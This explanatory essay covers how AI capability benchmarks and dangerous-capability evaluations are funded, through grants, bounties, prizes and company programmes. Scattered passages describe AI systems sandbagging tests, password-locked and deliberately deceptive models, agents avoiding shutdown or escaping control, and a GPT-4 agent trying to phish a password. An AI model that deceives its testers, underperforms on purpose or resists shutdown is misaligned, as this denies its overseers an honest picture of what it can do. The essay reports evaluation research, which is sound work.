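# Funding AI Safety Benchmarks and Dangerous-Capability Evaluations

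## What benchmarks and dangerous-capability evaluations are, and why funders pay for them

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks cover ordinary skills such as mathematics or programming. Others cover skills that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or advising a novice on a biological weapon. Tests of harmful skills are called dangerous-capability evaluations, and AI companies and governments use them to decide what precautions a new system needs.

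Outside groups write many of these tests and need funding to do it. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for tests of AI agents in 2023 and published a second request, centred on catastrophic risks, in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, offered bounties for new tests in late 2024. Paying for a test seems simple because the finished product is a folder of files that the funder can open, run and count. Most AI safety research doesn't give funders something so easy to check when it is delivered.

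### The parts of a task

Suppose a programmer writes a task set in a small accounting firm with three computers. The AI system under test has an ordinary user's account on the first computer, and a file somewhere on the third contains a forty-character code. The system has eight hours to find the code and submit it.

The version of that description given to the system is called the task's *instructions*, and it has to cover everything that affects the score. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggests as a rule of thumb that two experts in the subject should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed.

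The *environment* is the three computers, which are simulated and sealed off from the real internet. The programmer has left a known weakness in one of them. The *tools* are whatever the system may use to act there, in this case a command line, a text editor and a program that lists the machines on a network.

The *scoring rule* is a few lines of code that compare the submitted string with the planted one, regardless of what the system wrote about its own progress. Anthropic makes the same distinction with a flight-booking example, where the tester checks whether a reservation exists in the database, whatever the system told the customer. A careful programmer also supplies a reference solution, a worked answer that passes the scoring rule, to prove that the task can be done. Few real tasks have an answer that is so easy to check. To score a written laboratory plan, the tester needs human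 experts, who are slow and expensive, or another language model, whose verdicts need regular comparison with human ones.

The last element is the *human baseline*, the score of people with a stated level of skill on the same task. Suppose the programmer hires six professional security testers, and four find the code, typically in about five hours. Without that figure, nobody could tell whether an AI system that succeeds three times in ten is impressive or weak. Coefficient Giving often wants baselines from both professionals and novices, because the relevant comparison depends on whether the threat is a system that replaces an expert or one that helps a beginner.

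A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot log in to anything. To attempt the task, it has to be made into an *agent*, which is a language model joined to a program that carries out the model's instructions and returns the results to it. The AI Security Institute describes the *scaffold* as the tools, prompting procedures and error handling around the model that make this work. Scaffolds can change scores a good deal, though how much is uncertain. Coefficient Giving cites an evaluation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's o1-preview did significantly better after changes to its scaffold. It also cites a study of the older GPT-4 in which further training on the task raised performance by 26 percentage points, while improvements to the agent made no statistically significant difference. *Elicitation* is the general name for trying to get a model to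 show the most it can do.

A model's results also vary from one attempt to the next, so testers run several. If our agent finds the code in three attempts out of ten, its success rate is 30 percent. Anthropic describes two other ways to report such a result. One is the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, which matters to someone worried about attackers who can keep trying. For ten independent attempts at this rate, that chance is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. The other is the chance that all of them succeed, which matters to a business that wants a dependable assistant. Here it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million.

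### Benchmarks, evaluations and what they test

Two hundred such tasks with a common scoring rule would make a benchmark. An *evaluation* is the whole process of measuring a system: the tasks, the test conditions, the grading and the reporting. Usage varies. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for the set of tasks itself. It notes in a footnote that others call this a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the overall activity. Coefficient Giving separates the two, and other funders have good reason to do the same, because a grant for a benchmark pays only for the tasks. The scores come later, often from people the funder has never met, who use their own scaffold and budget and decide for themselves how many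 attempts are fair.

Everything so far concerns capability, meaning what a system can do. The Network treats *propensity* evaluations, which measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, as a separate field. The accounting-firm task shows whether an agent can break into the third computer when told to. It would take a different test, one of the agent's behaviour or values, to show whether it would break in uninvited because that was the quickest route to some harmless goal. If a model refuses to attempt the break-in, a capability tester has learned little and rewrites the prompt until the model tries, whereas a propensity tester records the refusal as a result.

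General and dangerous capabilities are harder to separate. The AI Security Institute counts tests of dangerous actions as dangerous-capability evaluations, along with tests of the foundational skills those actions require. Read loosely, that definition could include a lot of ordinary programming. Coefficient Giving instead ranks tests, preferring a test of cyberattack to one of general coding, and a test of the hardest steps in a cyberattack to both. Even respected tests fall short by that standard. Coefficient Giving judges that Cybench, a set of security puzzles whose hardest items take people days, measures a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability but doesn't directly test skills such as finding the rare, previously unknown software flaws that elite attackers exploit. The accounting-firm task, with its three computers and planted weakness, is even further from testing such skills.

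### Promises that depend on tests

Part of the demand for dangerous-capability tests comes from *if-then commitments*, in which developers promise that if a model has capability X, they will hold back its release or further development until safeguard Y is in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, gives the example of a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, and no relevant expertise. The "tripwire" is a model's ability to give that person, through coaching, a substantial chance (for instance, above 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Once a model can do this, its developer may release it only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined user from getting such coaching. The developer must also protect the model's weights (the numbers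 that make up the trained model) so well that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

The appeal is partly political. People who expect such a model next year and people who never expect one can sign the same commitment, because the sceptics think they will have to do little beyond the testing. The approach has spread widely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which set capability thresholds. Regulators have followed. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, and a California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

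Each of these thresholds needs a test that can detect when a model has crossed it, and a company can adopt a threshold before anybody knows how to build the test. The most direct test of Karnofsky's tripwire would be to give novices a model and some equipment and see whether they produced a weapon, but nobody can run that test. A laboratory study with a harmless stand-in organism is possible but slow and expensive. So when Karnofsky wrote, most testers used much easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on those probably could not coach someone through making a weapon, but a good score does not show whether it could.

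Anthropic, which published the first version of its if-then policy in September 2023, ran into this problem. Anthropic (2026) reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not enough to show that it was high either. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It concluded that the science of evaluation could not yet give decisive answers. It restructured the policy partly for this reason, and also cited slow government action and safeguards too demanding for one company alone. The table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that matches capability thresholds to safeguards is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

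Anthropic is describing its own difficulties, and a company has reasons to prefer looser promises, but others have raised similar concerns about the tests. In 2025, Coefficient Giving worried that evaluations were too immature for the role that if-then commitments gave them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge in 2026. The commitments created a need for good tests without giving anyone the job of producing them. Developers would have a conflict of interest in that job, because a developer that builds a sensitive test may be the first to have to pay for the safeguards it triggers.

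### Why a published test needs a patron

Economists would expect a shortage here even if building the tests were easy. A published benchmark is close to a *public good*: one laboratory's use of it leaves just as much for the next, and its authors cannot easily stop anyone from using it without paying. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the consequence in a short model. Let *V* be the value to society of a benchmark's validity, *B*, and let *C* be the cost of the investment, *I*, that produces it. Society does best by choosing the investment that maximises

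*V*(*B*) − *C*(*I*).

A private builder collects only a fraction α of the value, somewhere between zero and one, and so maximises

α*V*(*B*) − *C*(*I*).

The builder stops spending when another dollar would return less than a dollar to the builder, even though it would still return more than a dollar to society as a whole. As an invented example, suppose that spending *I* thousand dollars on a test creates 20√*I* thousand dollars of value. The best amount for society is then $100,000, which creates $200,000 of value. A builder who can collect a fifth of the value would get back $40,000 and lose $60,000 by spending that much, and would do best to spend $4,000.

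The size of that gap depends on the curve I chose, so nothing should hang on it.

Esposito and Zhang's result likewise follows from assuming that α is below one, and it does not show how large the shortfall is. That shortfall is probably small for tests of commercially useful skills, because AI companies want those tests for their own products and can advertise the scores. A high score on a test of weapons advice attracts no customers, so the case for outside funding is strongest for tests of that kind.

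Tests also differ from other public goods, such as lighthouses, which remain just as useful when more ships rely on them. Publishing a test can spoil it, because its tasks may end up in the data on which developers train the next models. A builder can prevent this by keeping the tasks private, but then fewer people can use or inspect them.

### Two ways to pay

A funder who decides to fill the gap can pay before or after the work is done. *Market Shaping Resources*, from the University of Chicago's Market Shaping Accelerator, distinguishes *push funding*, which pays for inputs, from *pull funding*, which pays for outputs and outcomes. A research grant is push funding because the grantee receives the money in advance and keeps it even if the test turns out badly. A prize or bounty is pull funding because the builder is paid only if the result meets stated conditions. *Selecting Innovation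 Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) compares such arrangements by who carries the risk and who has the authority to decide. A grant leaves most of the risk of failure with the funder, while a bounty shifts most of it to the builder.

Many schemes combine upfront funding with payment for finished work. The AI Security Institute gave applicants whose designs it approved £2,000 for computing costs and promised a further payment once the finished work met its criteria. It expected that payment to be between £3,000 and £15,000 for a successful task.

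Pull funding suits goods that a buyer can inspect, and a benchmark can be inspected only in part. Its funder can check within days that the two hundred tasks exist, that the scoring code runs and that the report includes the human baseline, whereas someone who funds a theory of how AI systems form goals may wait years to learn whether it was useful. But whether a benchmark is a safe purchase also depends on its construct validity, contamination and saturation, which are harder to check on delivery. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence about the capability that the test claims to measure. *Contamination* occurs when a model is exposed to the tasks or their solutions, in training or during the test itself. *Saturation* occurs when the best models all score near the top, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Contamination and saturation can both set in after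 the funder has accepted the work and paid for it.

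## Open Philanthropy's requests for proposals of 2023 and 2025

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered to fund benchmarks that would show how close AI agents were to doing consequential real-world work. Experts disagreed about where the rapid progress of models such as GPT-4 would lead. Some expected agents built from language models to outperform human professionals at virtually every task within five to twenty years. Others thought the models would change a few industries modestly and then stall. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence.

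Open Philanthropy argued that existing benchmarks could not settle the disagreement about AI's danger. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, worried and sceptical experts disagreed about the danger but made the same forecasts for MATH and MMLU, two standard question-and-answer tests, so scores on those tests could not show which group was right. The few benchmarks that did test agents were not much better. Some used video games or text adventures, whose connection to the real world is debatable. Others set errands, such as finding the café closest to a university library, but even a perfect score on these would not show how close an agent was to doing a professional's job.

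Open Philanthropy wanted tests whose results people could extrapolate to judge whether AI agents could replace humans in large professions, cause destruction on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, or greatly speed up research, especially AI research. It also wanted high scores to make sceptics much more open to the possibility of catastrophe, and low scores to reassure worried experts for the time being.

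### What applicants could propose

Grants were to range from $300,000 to $3 million over six months to two years, and anyone could apply, including individuals. Companies could receive money if they spent it only on the project. In return, recipients had to deliver a set of tasks in which an agent pursues an objective in some environment, and at least one agent's scores on them. The environment could include people. In one of the funder's examples, an agent has two hours and a fixed budget to produce a good dinner for four, one of them vegetarian, and would have to order the ingredients online and hire a human cook.

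Open Philanthropy excluded much of what usually counts as AI safety work. It ruled out tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests, because it wanted to know how well an agent performs when it doesn't refuse. It also excluded tests of a model's values or fairness, benchmarks for models that only answer questions, and projects whose main aim was a better agent. Some agent-building was still necessary to produce baseline scores. Controlled trials and expert surveys had a separate call, the *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*, which closed in May 2024 after $2 million in grants.

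Open Philanthropy pointed applicants to METR's example tasks and its standard format for sharing them. It disclosed that Ajeya Cotra, who led the request, is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation from which METR grew.

### The three Cs

Open Philanthropy ranked proposals chiefly on three properties, which it called the "three Cs": construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale.

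Open Philanthropy explained construct validity with an example from psychology. An interviewer who wants to measure well-being might ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, but an unhappy person may claim to be content because that answer is more acceptable, and so get a high score despite low well-being. The benchmarks were meant to measure how much impact agents would have on the real world in the near future, so Open Philanthropy preferred tasks from real professions, in settings as realistic as cost and safety allowed. Proposals built on games had to meet a higher standard. There is no obvious way to infer real-world impact from skill at chess, so a sceptic and an enthusiast would draw different conclusions from the same result.

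Near-term impact is very hard to measure. A benchmark could measure bookkeeping skill perfectly and still be a poor guide to how many bookkeepers lose their jobs, which also depends on prices, law and habit. The slides for the funder's webinar that month, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, define a valid benchmark as one that measures the skill it claims to measure, which is an easier standard to meet. A benchmark could meet it without helping to resolve the original dispute.

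*Consequential tasks* are those whose solution would matter a great deal in itself. Open Philanthropy took one example from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had proposed asking an AI system to make a million dollars. But it asked only that the hardest task or tasks in a set take a typical expert, in a fairly common and well-paid profession, a few hours or more. It compared this with tests that Anthropic had planned for its own models, on gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, which were meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. Most tasks in a set could be shorter, and Open Philanthropy said it might fund easier benchmarks if it received too few ambitious proposals.

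The third property, a *continuous scale*, concerns warning time. Several benchmarks had recently gone from scores below 10 percent to scores above 50 percent with little in between, which leaves no time for warning. This can happen when a task has several steps and the agent must get all of them right. Suppose there are five steps and the agent succeeds at each independently with probability *p*. Its chance of finishing is *p*⁵, so if *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the score rises from 8 to 59 percent. If testers instead start the agent at each step in turn and award a fifth of a point for each success, the average score rises from 60 to 90 percent.

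Open Philanthropy suggested measuring partial success by starting an agent partway through a task, asking experts to rate how close an attempt came on a scale from 0 to 100, or counting how often a human had to help. Its main example was an early test in which an agent built on GPT-4 tried to trick a volunteer into giving up a password. The agent researched its target online and wrote a reasonable email, but the web page it made looked unconvincing. Recording only that the agent failed would lose most of this information. A benchmark builder could turn the steps into separate, easier tasks, such as copying a university's login page. Some tasks also have a natural quantity to measure, such as how much an agent improves the performance of a small AI model. However, Open Philanthropy admitted that it did not know how to guarantee a smooth scale.

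### Four properties the funder would give up

To get the three Cs, Open Philanthropy was willing to sacrifice four other things that people normally want from a benchmark.

The first was cheap running: a single task could take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to attempt. Objective scoring was another, so builders could rely on human judgement where no program could do the grading. The webinar slides give the case of call-centre work, where the question of whether an agent has overtaken human staff depends on what customers prefer. Exact reproducibility could go too, because people and live websites do not behave the same way twice. Finally, the funder would accept ten or twenty tasks, although WebArena, a well-known test of agents on websites, has 812. (Small sets make for noisier scores.)

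Three of these four properties are the easiest for a funder to check on delivery. Staff can count the tasks, run the scoring code and see whether a second run gives the same result, but they can only argue about near-term impact. I think the trade-off was right, since 800 simple errands would not have settled anything, but it left the funder relying on expert judgement for the properties it cared about most.

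### What the first round paid for

The 2023 request closed in July 2024, after Open Philanthropy had made $25 million in grants. Individual grants appear in short public notices, such as Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, was the main source of the money that Open Philanthropy directed. The table lists sixteen first-round grants, with the project leader's name where the notice gives it.

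| Recipient | Sum | Subject of the work | Notice |
|---|---:|---|---|
| FutureHouse | $2,946,250 | Biology research and development | Good Ventures |
| Stanford (Percy Liang) | $2,937,000 | Cyberattack | Good Ventures |
| New York University (Alex Leader, Dan Zhao, He He) | $2,077,350 | Cyber operations | Good Ventures |
| University of Maryland (Yizheng Chen) | $1,721,079 | Cybersecurity | Open Philanthropy |
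| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | Judging, replicating and conducting research | Good Ventures |
| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | Speeding up AI research | Good Ventures |
| Princeton (Karthik Narasimhan) | $1,045,620 | Software engineering | Good Ventures |
| Stanford (Tatsunori Hashimoto) | $880,000 | Ideas for machine-learning research | Open Philanthropy |
| Princeton (Arvind Narayanan) | $863,143 | AI research and development | Open Philanthropy |
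| University of Illinois Foundation (Daniel Kang) | $800,000 | Hacking | Open Philanthropy |
| Boston University (Najoung Kim, Sebastian Schuster) | $756,396 | Academic machine-learning research | Good Ventures |
| Carnegie Mellon (Graham Neubig) | $547,452 | Web-based work of software engineers, managers and accountants | Good Ventures |
| Cambridge in America (Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo, Lucy Cheke) | $517,693 | Data science | Good Ventures |
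| Straumli (Paul Bricman) | $400,000 | Cyberattack | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthew Kenney | $397,350 | Speeding up AI research | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Minnesota (Dongyeop Kang) | $74,132 | Legal work | Open Philanthropy |

These sixteen grants add up to about $18.7 million, roughly three-quarters of the announced total, so the list is incomplete. Eleven went to universities or to bodies that raise money for them. The smallest is far below the advertised minimum of $300,000. Hashimoto's grant paid for a large experiment on whether agents can generate research ideas. Calling this a benchmark is slightly loose, but Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*, which copies the funder's own entry, links the grant to the 2023 request.

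Although the request began with the labour market, little of the money went to tests of ordinary office work. Software engineering, accounting and management, data science and law together account for about $2.2 million, or 12 percent of the documented sum, including the Princeton and Carnegie Mellon grants that later drew objections. Hacking and cybersecurity account for $7.9 million, or 42 percent, and AI and machine-learning research for $3.9 million. The funder was therefore already paying mostly for tests with some bearing on catastrophe before it made that a condition of funding.

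Some of the work came into use quickly. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for science, received its grant in March 2024 and announced LAB-Bench, a biology test with 2,457 questions, that July (Rodriques, *LAB-Bench*, 2024). British and American government testers then used LAB-Bench and Cybench, another product of the first round, to examine Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. This is good evidence that the tests were wanted, but it doesn't establish that they measured the right thing. Funding from the 2023 request also continued after it closed. In April 2025, Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks* recorded a further $265,000 for hacking work that Kang had begun with a January 2024 grant.

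The notices are only a few sentences long. They list the recipient, amount and purpose, but no conditions for accepting the finished test, so an outsider can't tell what would have counted as a failure.

### A narrower and harder request in 2025

The second call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on improving capability evaluations, opened in early 2025. Grants now ranged from $200,000 to $5 million, and applications were due by 1 April, according to the accompanying announcement, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*. The first step took an hour or less. Those who passed it spent another two to six hours on a full proposal, and Open Philanthropy's staff then worked with promising applicants on the plan and budget.

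In 2025, Open Philanthropy still hoped that better tests would narrow disagreements about AI. But companies and governments had begun to make if-then commitments that depended on test results, which gave the work a more urgent purpose and explains most of the changes in the criteria.

Open Philanthropy now restricted new benchmarks to *global catastrophic risks*, meaning harm on an enormous scale, such as threats to billions of lives. It named four areas of interest:

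- AI research and development, because systems that automate it could advance faster than society can respond.
- Rapid mastery of unfamiliar, hostile environments, an ability that matters if an AI system escapes human control.
- Skills for undermining human oversight, such as scheming, persuasion and a model's awareness of its own situation.
- Cyberattack, preferably from the first reconnaissance to the final damage, with scores tied to what particular kinds of attacker can do.

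Applicants who wanted to test an ability that was not on the list had to explain, step by step, why it was necessary for a catastrophe. Biology is not on the list, although it had received one of the largest grants of the first round. Open Philanthropy treated AI research partly as a stand-in for research in other fields. Machine learning gives quick feedback, needs little physical work and has plenty of training data, so AI systems will probably become good at it before they become good at biology or chemistry. If so, weak performance on AI research is evidence that a system is also weak at weapons research. Strong performance would be at most an early warning, because the same system might still fail at laboratory work.

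Open Philanthropy's most ambitious request was for tests that can *rule in* a risk, meaning that a strong enough score would be compelling evidence that a system could cause serious harm. Many existing tests could only rule a risk out, as Luca Righetti, a member of its staff, had argued. Open Philanthropy expected that ruling in a risk would require harder and more relevant tasks, broader testing, determined efforts to find the upper limit of a model's capabilities, further tests after release, and close work with subject experts, though it said even these might not be enough.

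In 2023 Open Philanthropy required the hardest tasks to take a typical expert a few hours, but in 2025 it wanted tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. It justified the change by pointing to how quickly models had caught up with earlier tests. When the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath appeared, the best models solved less than 2 percent of its problems. By the time of the 2025 request, OpenAI had reported 25 percent for its model o3, although o3 used far more computing power and OpenAI had access to the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, o3 scored 87.7 percent, compared with 69.7 percent for experts with doctorates.

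Human baselines for hard tasks are expensive. Suppose three experts each spend three days on every task, at a hypothetical rate of $1,500 a day. Baselines for twenty tasks would cost $270,000, and baselines for two hundred would cost $2.7 million, over half of the largest grant on offer. This may be why Open Philanthropy listed human baselines as a bonus rather than a requirement, though it gave no reason. The lack of a requirement matters most for tests meant to trigger safeguards.

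Of the three Cs, Open Philanthropy kept construct validity in 2025 and made it more specific. Builders were to choose the hardest or most necessary steps toward a catastrophe, include the most difficult of them, and make a high score depend on the agent working out and combining the steps itself. Requirements for relevance and difficulty replaced the one for consequential tasks. The continuous scale went from a priority to a bonus, which I find the least convincing change. If each task takes a leading expert a week, every model may score zero until one suddenly scores higher, the kind of jump Open Philanthropy had tried to avoid in 2023. Easier subtasks would help, and the 2025 text recommends them for telling weak systems apart, but a builder short of money could leave them out.

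Another new requirement was a private test set. Builders had to withhold a representative sample of tasks from publication and measure the difference between a model's scores on published and unpublished tasks, since a large gap suggests contamination. They also had to document the model, scaffold, prompts and any other enhancements behind each score. The 2023 priorities included none of this, and mentioned unpublished benchmarks mainly as a way to limit how much a benchmark might help AI developers.

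A commenter on the announcement called the companies' safety frameworks "safety-washing" and argued that no useful decision follows from scores on tests like Cybench. The funder's representative replied that companies were not the main audience, and that voluntary frameworks should not be how such decisions are made in the long run. The representative called the existing tests useful but imperfect proxies that would have to become harder and more robust before anyone could rely on them. This reply answers the charge of serving company publicity but does not fully answer the objection that the scores lead to no useful decision, because a better test changes little unless someone has both the power and the will to act on the result.

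### Paying for methods and access

In 2023, Open Philanthropy required successful applicants to produce a benchmark. In 2025, it added two strands because it thought new tasks alone would not fix the problems with evaluation.

One strand was the science of evaluation. Testers can find out what a model does today but struggle to predict what it will do next year, or next month with a better scaffold. Coefficient Giving lists open questions such as how much each kind of enhancement adds to a score, when an improvement should trigger a new round of tests, and whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones. Other questions concern deception. A developer might train a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test in a way outsiders could not easily detect, or a model might underperform of its own accord, which researchers call *sandbagging*. One way to study this is to train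 a "password-locked" model, which hides a skill unless the prompt contains a password, and then check whether testers without the password can recover the skill. Because the researchers know the skill is there, they can measure how much the testers missed. In one such study, further training efficiently recovered hidden skills.

The other strand was access for outside testers. Independent testing avoids developers' conflict of interest, but giving outsiders access creates security problems, which grow as companies guard their models more closely. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much access a tester needs for each kind of conclusion. It was also interested in technical solutions, such as *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else, and *secure enclaves*, sealed areas of a processor where a test can run on a model that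 the tester never sees. In the strictest version, the tester learns nothing about how the model is built, and the company does not learn which tests were run. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that this would still need significant breakthroughs to work on the largest models.

Applicants were much more enthusiastic about benchmarks than about the other two strands. A week before the deadline, a member of the funder's staff published *Evals projects I'd like to see*, a personal list of ideas. The staff member reported many strong proposals for new catastrophic-risk benchmarks but saw plenty of neglected opportunities in the other strands, and was most excited about outside access. Applicants may have preferred benchmarks because they are a familiar academic product that leads to a paper, while progress on access often depends on companies that have little reason to cooperate.

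### After the second round

Few grants from the second round are documented. The clearest example is from June 2025, when Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* announced $3,390,000 over three years for a benchmark from Dawn Song's team that would test models across a complete cyberattack. The grant closely fits the new criteria and is larger than any in the table above. Three years is a long time in this field, however. In the fifteen months between the two requests, models improved enough that the funder rewrote its standard of difficulty.

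The funder also supported related work by other routes. Good Ventures reported that Kang received $680,000 over two years, through the funder's general request on AI governance, to study what benchmarks measure in theory and in practice. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* lists a September 2025 gift of $10 million over three years to the research organisation RAND, but doesn't tie it to any request. The gift is for Canary, a project that develops evaluation methods, tests systems for dangerous capabilities and shares the findings with policymakers. It pays for a standing team, which can write new tests when the old ones are no longer useful.

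No third call for capability evaluations seems to have followed in 2026. When the 2025 request closed, Open Philanthropy directed late applicants to its AI governance request, which closed on 25 January 2026. According to the funder's notice, reproduced in Granted AI's *Request for Proposals*, staff would spend more time looking for critical gaps themselves, although further governance calls were likely. In summer 2026, the funder opened a call worth $10–30 million, which Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes as covering AI's effects on global health and well-being, particularly in poorer countries.

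## Bounties, prizes, company funding and government contracts

Open Philanthropy paid its grantees before they had built their tests. Other buyers pay only for work they have seen, or write their own specification and hire someone to meet it. The choice of arrangement affects who loses money when a test doesn't work, and often who can use the tasks afterwards.

### Bounties for single tasks

In late 2024, the AI Security Institute offered a bounty for tests of whether an agent could carry out risky work alone, such as copying itself across the internet. It also offered to buy or license scaffolds that made agents better at planning and programming. Applicants first submitted a design, which a member of the Institute's technical staff reviewed. Those who passed received £2,000 for computing and agreed a delivery date no later than 15 March 2025. They had to follow the Institute's written standard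 for such tests, and staff commented on the work in progress.

The Institute based the final payment on a rate of £100–200 per hour of development. It expected to pay £3,000–15,000, equivalent to 30 hours' work at the lower rate and 75 hours at the higher one. A builder whose finished task didn't meet the Institute's standard kept the money for computing but wasn't paid for the work. The Institute put its terms on intellectual property in separate documents. It extended the first deadline by two weeks because of high interest, but it doesn't seem to have published how many tasks it accepted.

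METR, which advised the Institute on this bounty, had already run its own, which paid for smaller pieces of work. Under its terms of February 2024, an idea earned a 10 percent chance of $200 if METR turned it into a full specification. A good written specification earned $200. A working task earned three times the estimated cost of hiring a person to do it, plus a bonus for qualities such as relevance to real threats. In METR's example, an engineer who charges $100 an hour needs ten hours for the task, so the base price is $3,000, or $4,500 with a 50 percent bonus. METR set the price when it approved the specification, so builders knew what an accepted task would earn before they started building it.

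METR wanted tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, and ideally some that would take more than twenty. Someone other than the author, with no inside knowledge, had to work through each task and log progress about every half-hour. This was meant to catch scoring bugs, ambiguous instructions, missing files and accidental shortcuts, and METR called such quality assurance the main difficulty in assessing submissions. The author could share the bounty with the tester, whose ten hours in the example above would cost about $1,000, a third of the base price. One such run proves that a person can finish the task, but it is a poor estimate of how long people usually take. Builders also had to keep tasks and solutions off the public web, and switch off their ChatGPT history while they worked, to keep the material out of future models' training data.

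The two price formulas give builders different incentives. For a task that takes 40 hours to build and that a professional can do in two, the Institute's rate gives £4,000–8,000, while METR's base price, at $100 an hour, is $600. For a task that takes ten hours to build and twenty to do, the figures are £1,000–2,000 and $6,000. METR's formula favours the long tasks METR had too few of, but it could also discourage someone from building an elaborate environment for a short but revealing test. Hourly pay avoids that problem but gives builders a reason to work slowly, unless staff are willing to question their hours.

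### Prizes for finished benchmarks

A prize sponsor can wait until a benchmark is complete before paying for it. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, opened its SafeBench competition in March 2024 with $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and gave entrants eleven months. According to the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the competition received nearly one hundred submissions, and the judges chose eight winners. Three received $50,000 each, and the other five received $20,000 each.

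Entrants chose what to build within four broad areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easily others could evaluate the measurements. The winners included AgentDojo, which tests whether an agent can resist malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and BioLP-bench, which asks models to find and correct errors in biological laboratory protocols. Another winner, Poser, consists of 324 pairs of models. One model in each pair was trained to be deceptive, so researchers can use the pairs to test methods of detecting deception.

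Entrants carried nearly all the financial risk. The prize fund comes to about $2,500 per entry if divided among a hundred entries, which would not pay for much of a benchmark. A team with no other income would have been unwise to build one just for the competition. Academic groups often have other income and can publish their work whether or not they win, so a prize is closer to a bonus for them.

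Cybench, a set of forty puzzles that won one of the three first prizes, had already received money in Open Philanthropy's first round of grants. The Center for AI Safety accepted any benchmark released after the competition opened, including one with a finished paper, so earlier funding was no obstacle. By the time the Center announced the prize, government testers and Anthropic had already used Cybench. The great advantage of paying late is that the funder can see such evidence of a test's value, which no grant-maker could have had at the start. But Open Philanthropy had taken the risk of funding Cybench before that evidence existed, and the $50,000 prize did not produce an additional test unless the hope of winning it had motivated the researchers.

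The prize money may still have been well spent. A grant pays the same for a good benchmark as for a mediocre one, and a later prize can reward the better work. (The Center gave the use of large datasets as one reason for the first prizes, though that description doesn't fit a set of forty puzzles.) However, a sponsor that wants more tests built would want entrants to say who had already funded them.

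The Center required entrants to publish their code and data by default, and considered exceptions case by case for benchmarks that dealt with dangerous capabilities. An open prize suits tests that outsiders can inspect and reuse. METR instead required secrecy, which makes sense for an organisation that buys tasks to use in its own evaluations.

### Money from AI companies

Companies that develop AI also pay for outside tests, despite the conflict of interest. Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* (2024) invited proposals in three areas. The company gave priority to tests for the capability levels in its own safety policy, including cyberattack, weapons and autonomous AI research. It also wanted measures of general scientific skill and social effects, and tools that would let experts who cannot program write evaluations. Anthropic hoped to fund tens of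 thousands of new science questions and tasks, and to run regular trials with thousands of participants, some with access to a model and some without.

The announcement lists ten principles for a good evaluation. It should be difficult enough to be relevant to dangerous or expert-level ability, and its content should be absent from training data. It should run efficiently on existing software and be large where possible, since Anthropic preferred 1,000 or 10,000 questions to 100. Subject experts should write or review it, and it should go beyond multiple choice where it can. Anthropic also recommended expert baselines and documentation detailed enough for others to reproduce the work. It advised builders to start with one to five questions, run a model on them and read the transcripts, because the test often turns out to be too easy or to measure something else. The last and most demanding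 principle is that a high score should lead experts to believe that the model could cause a major incident. Anthropic admitted that in most past cases models had scored highly but experts had then decided that the result was not enough to worry them.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy was willing to fund benchmarks that had few tasks and were expensive to run, while Anthropic asked for many tasks and low running costs. A company needs tests it can rerun on every new model, but ten slow, expensive tasks can be enough for a philanthropist trying to settle an argument about the future. Volume and efficiency are also much easier to verify than the tenth principle, which matters most, so a builder could satisfy most of the list with a test that fails the tenth.

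Anthropic's staff reviewed proposals as they arrived and gave successful applicants access to its specialists, including the team that attacks its models to find weaknesses. The company promised funding suited to each project's needs and stage, but did not specify amounts or who would own the results. Outsiders cannot tell from these terms whether the funding was effectively a grant, a fee or something in between.

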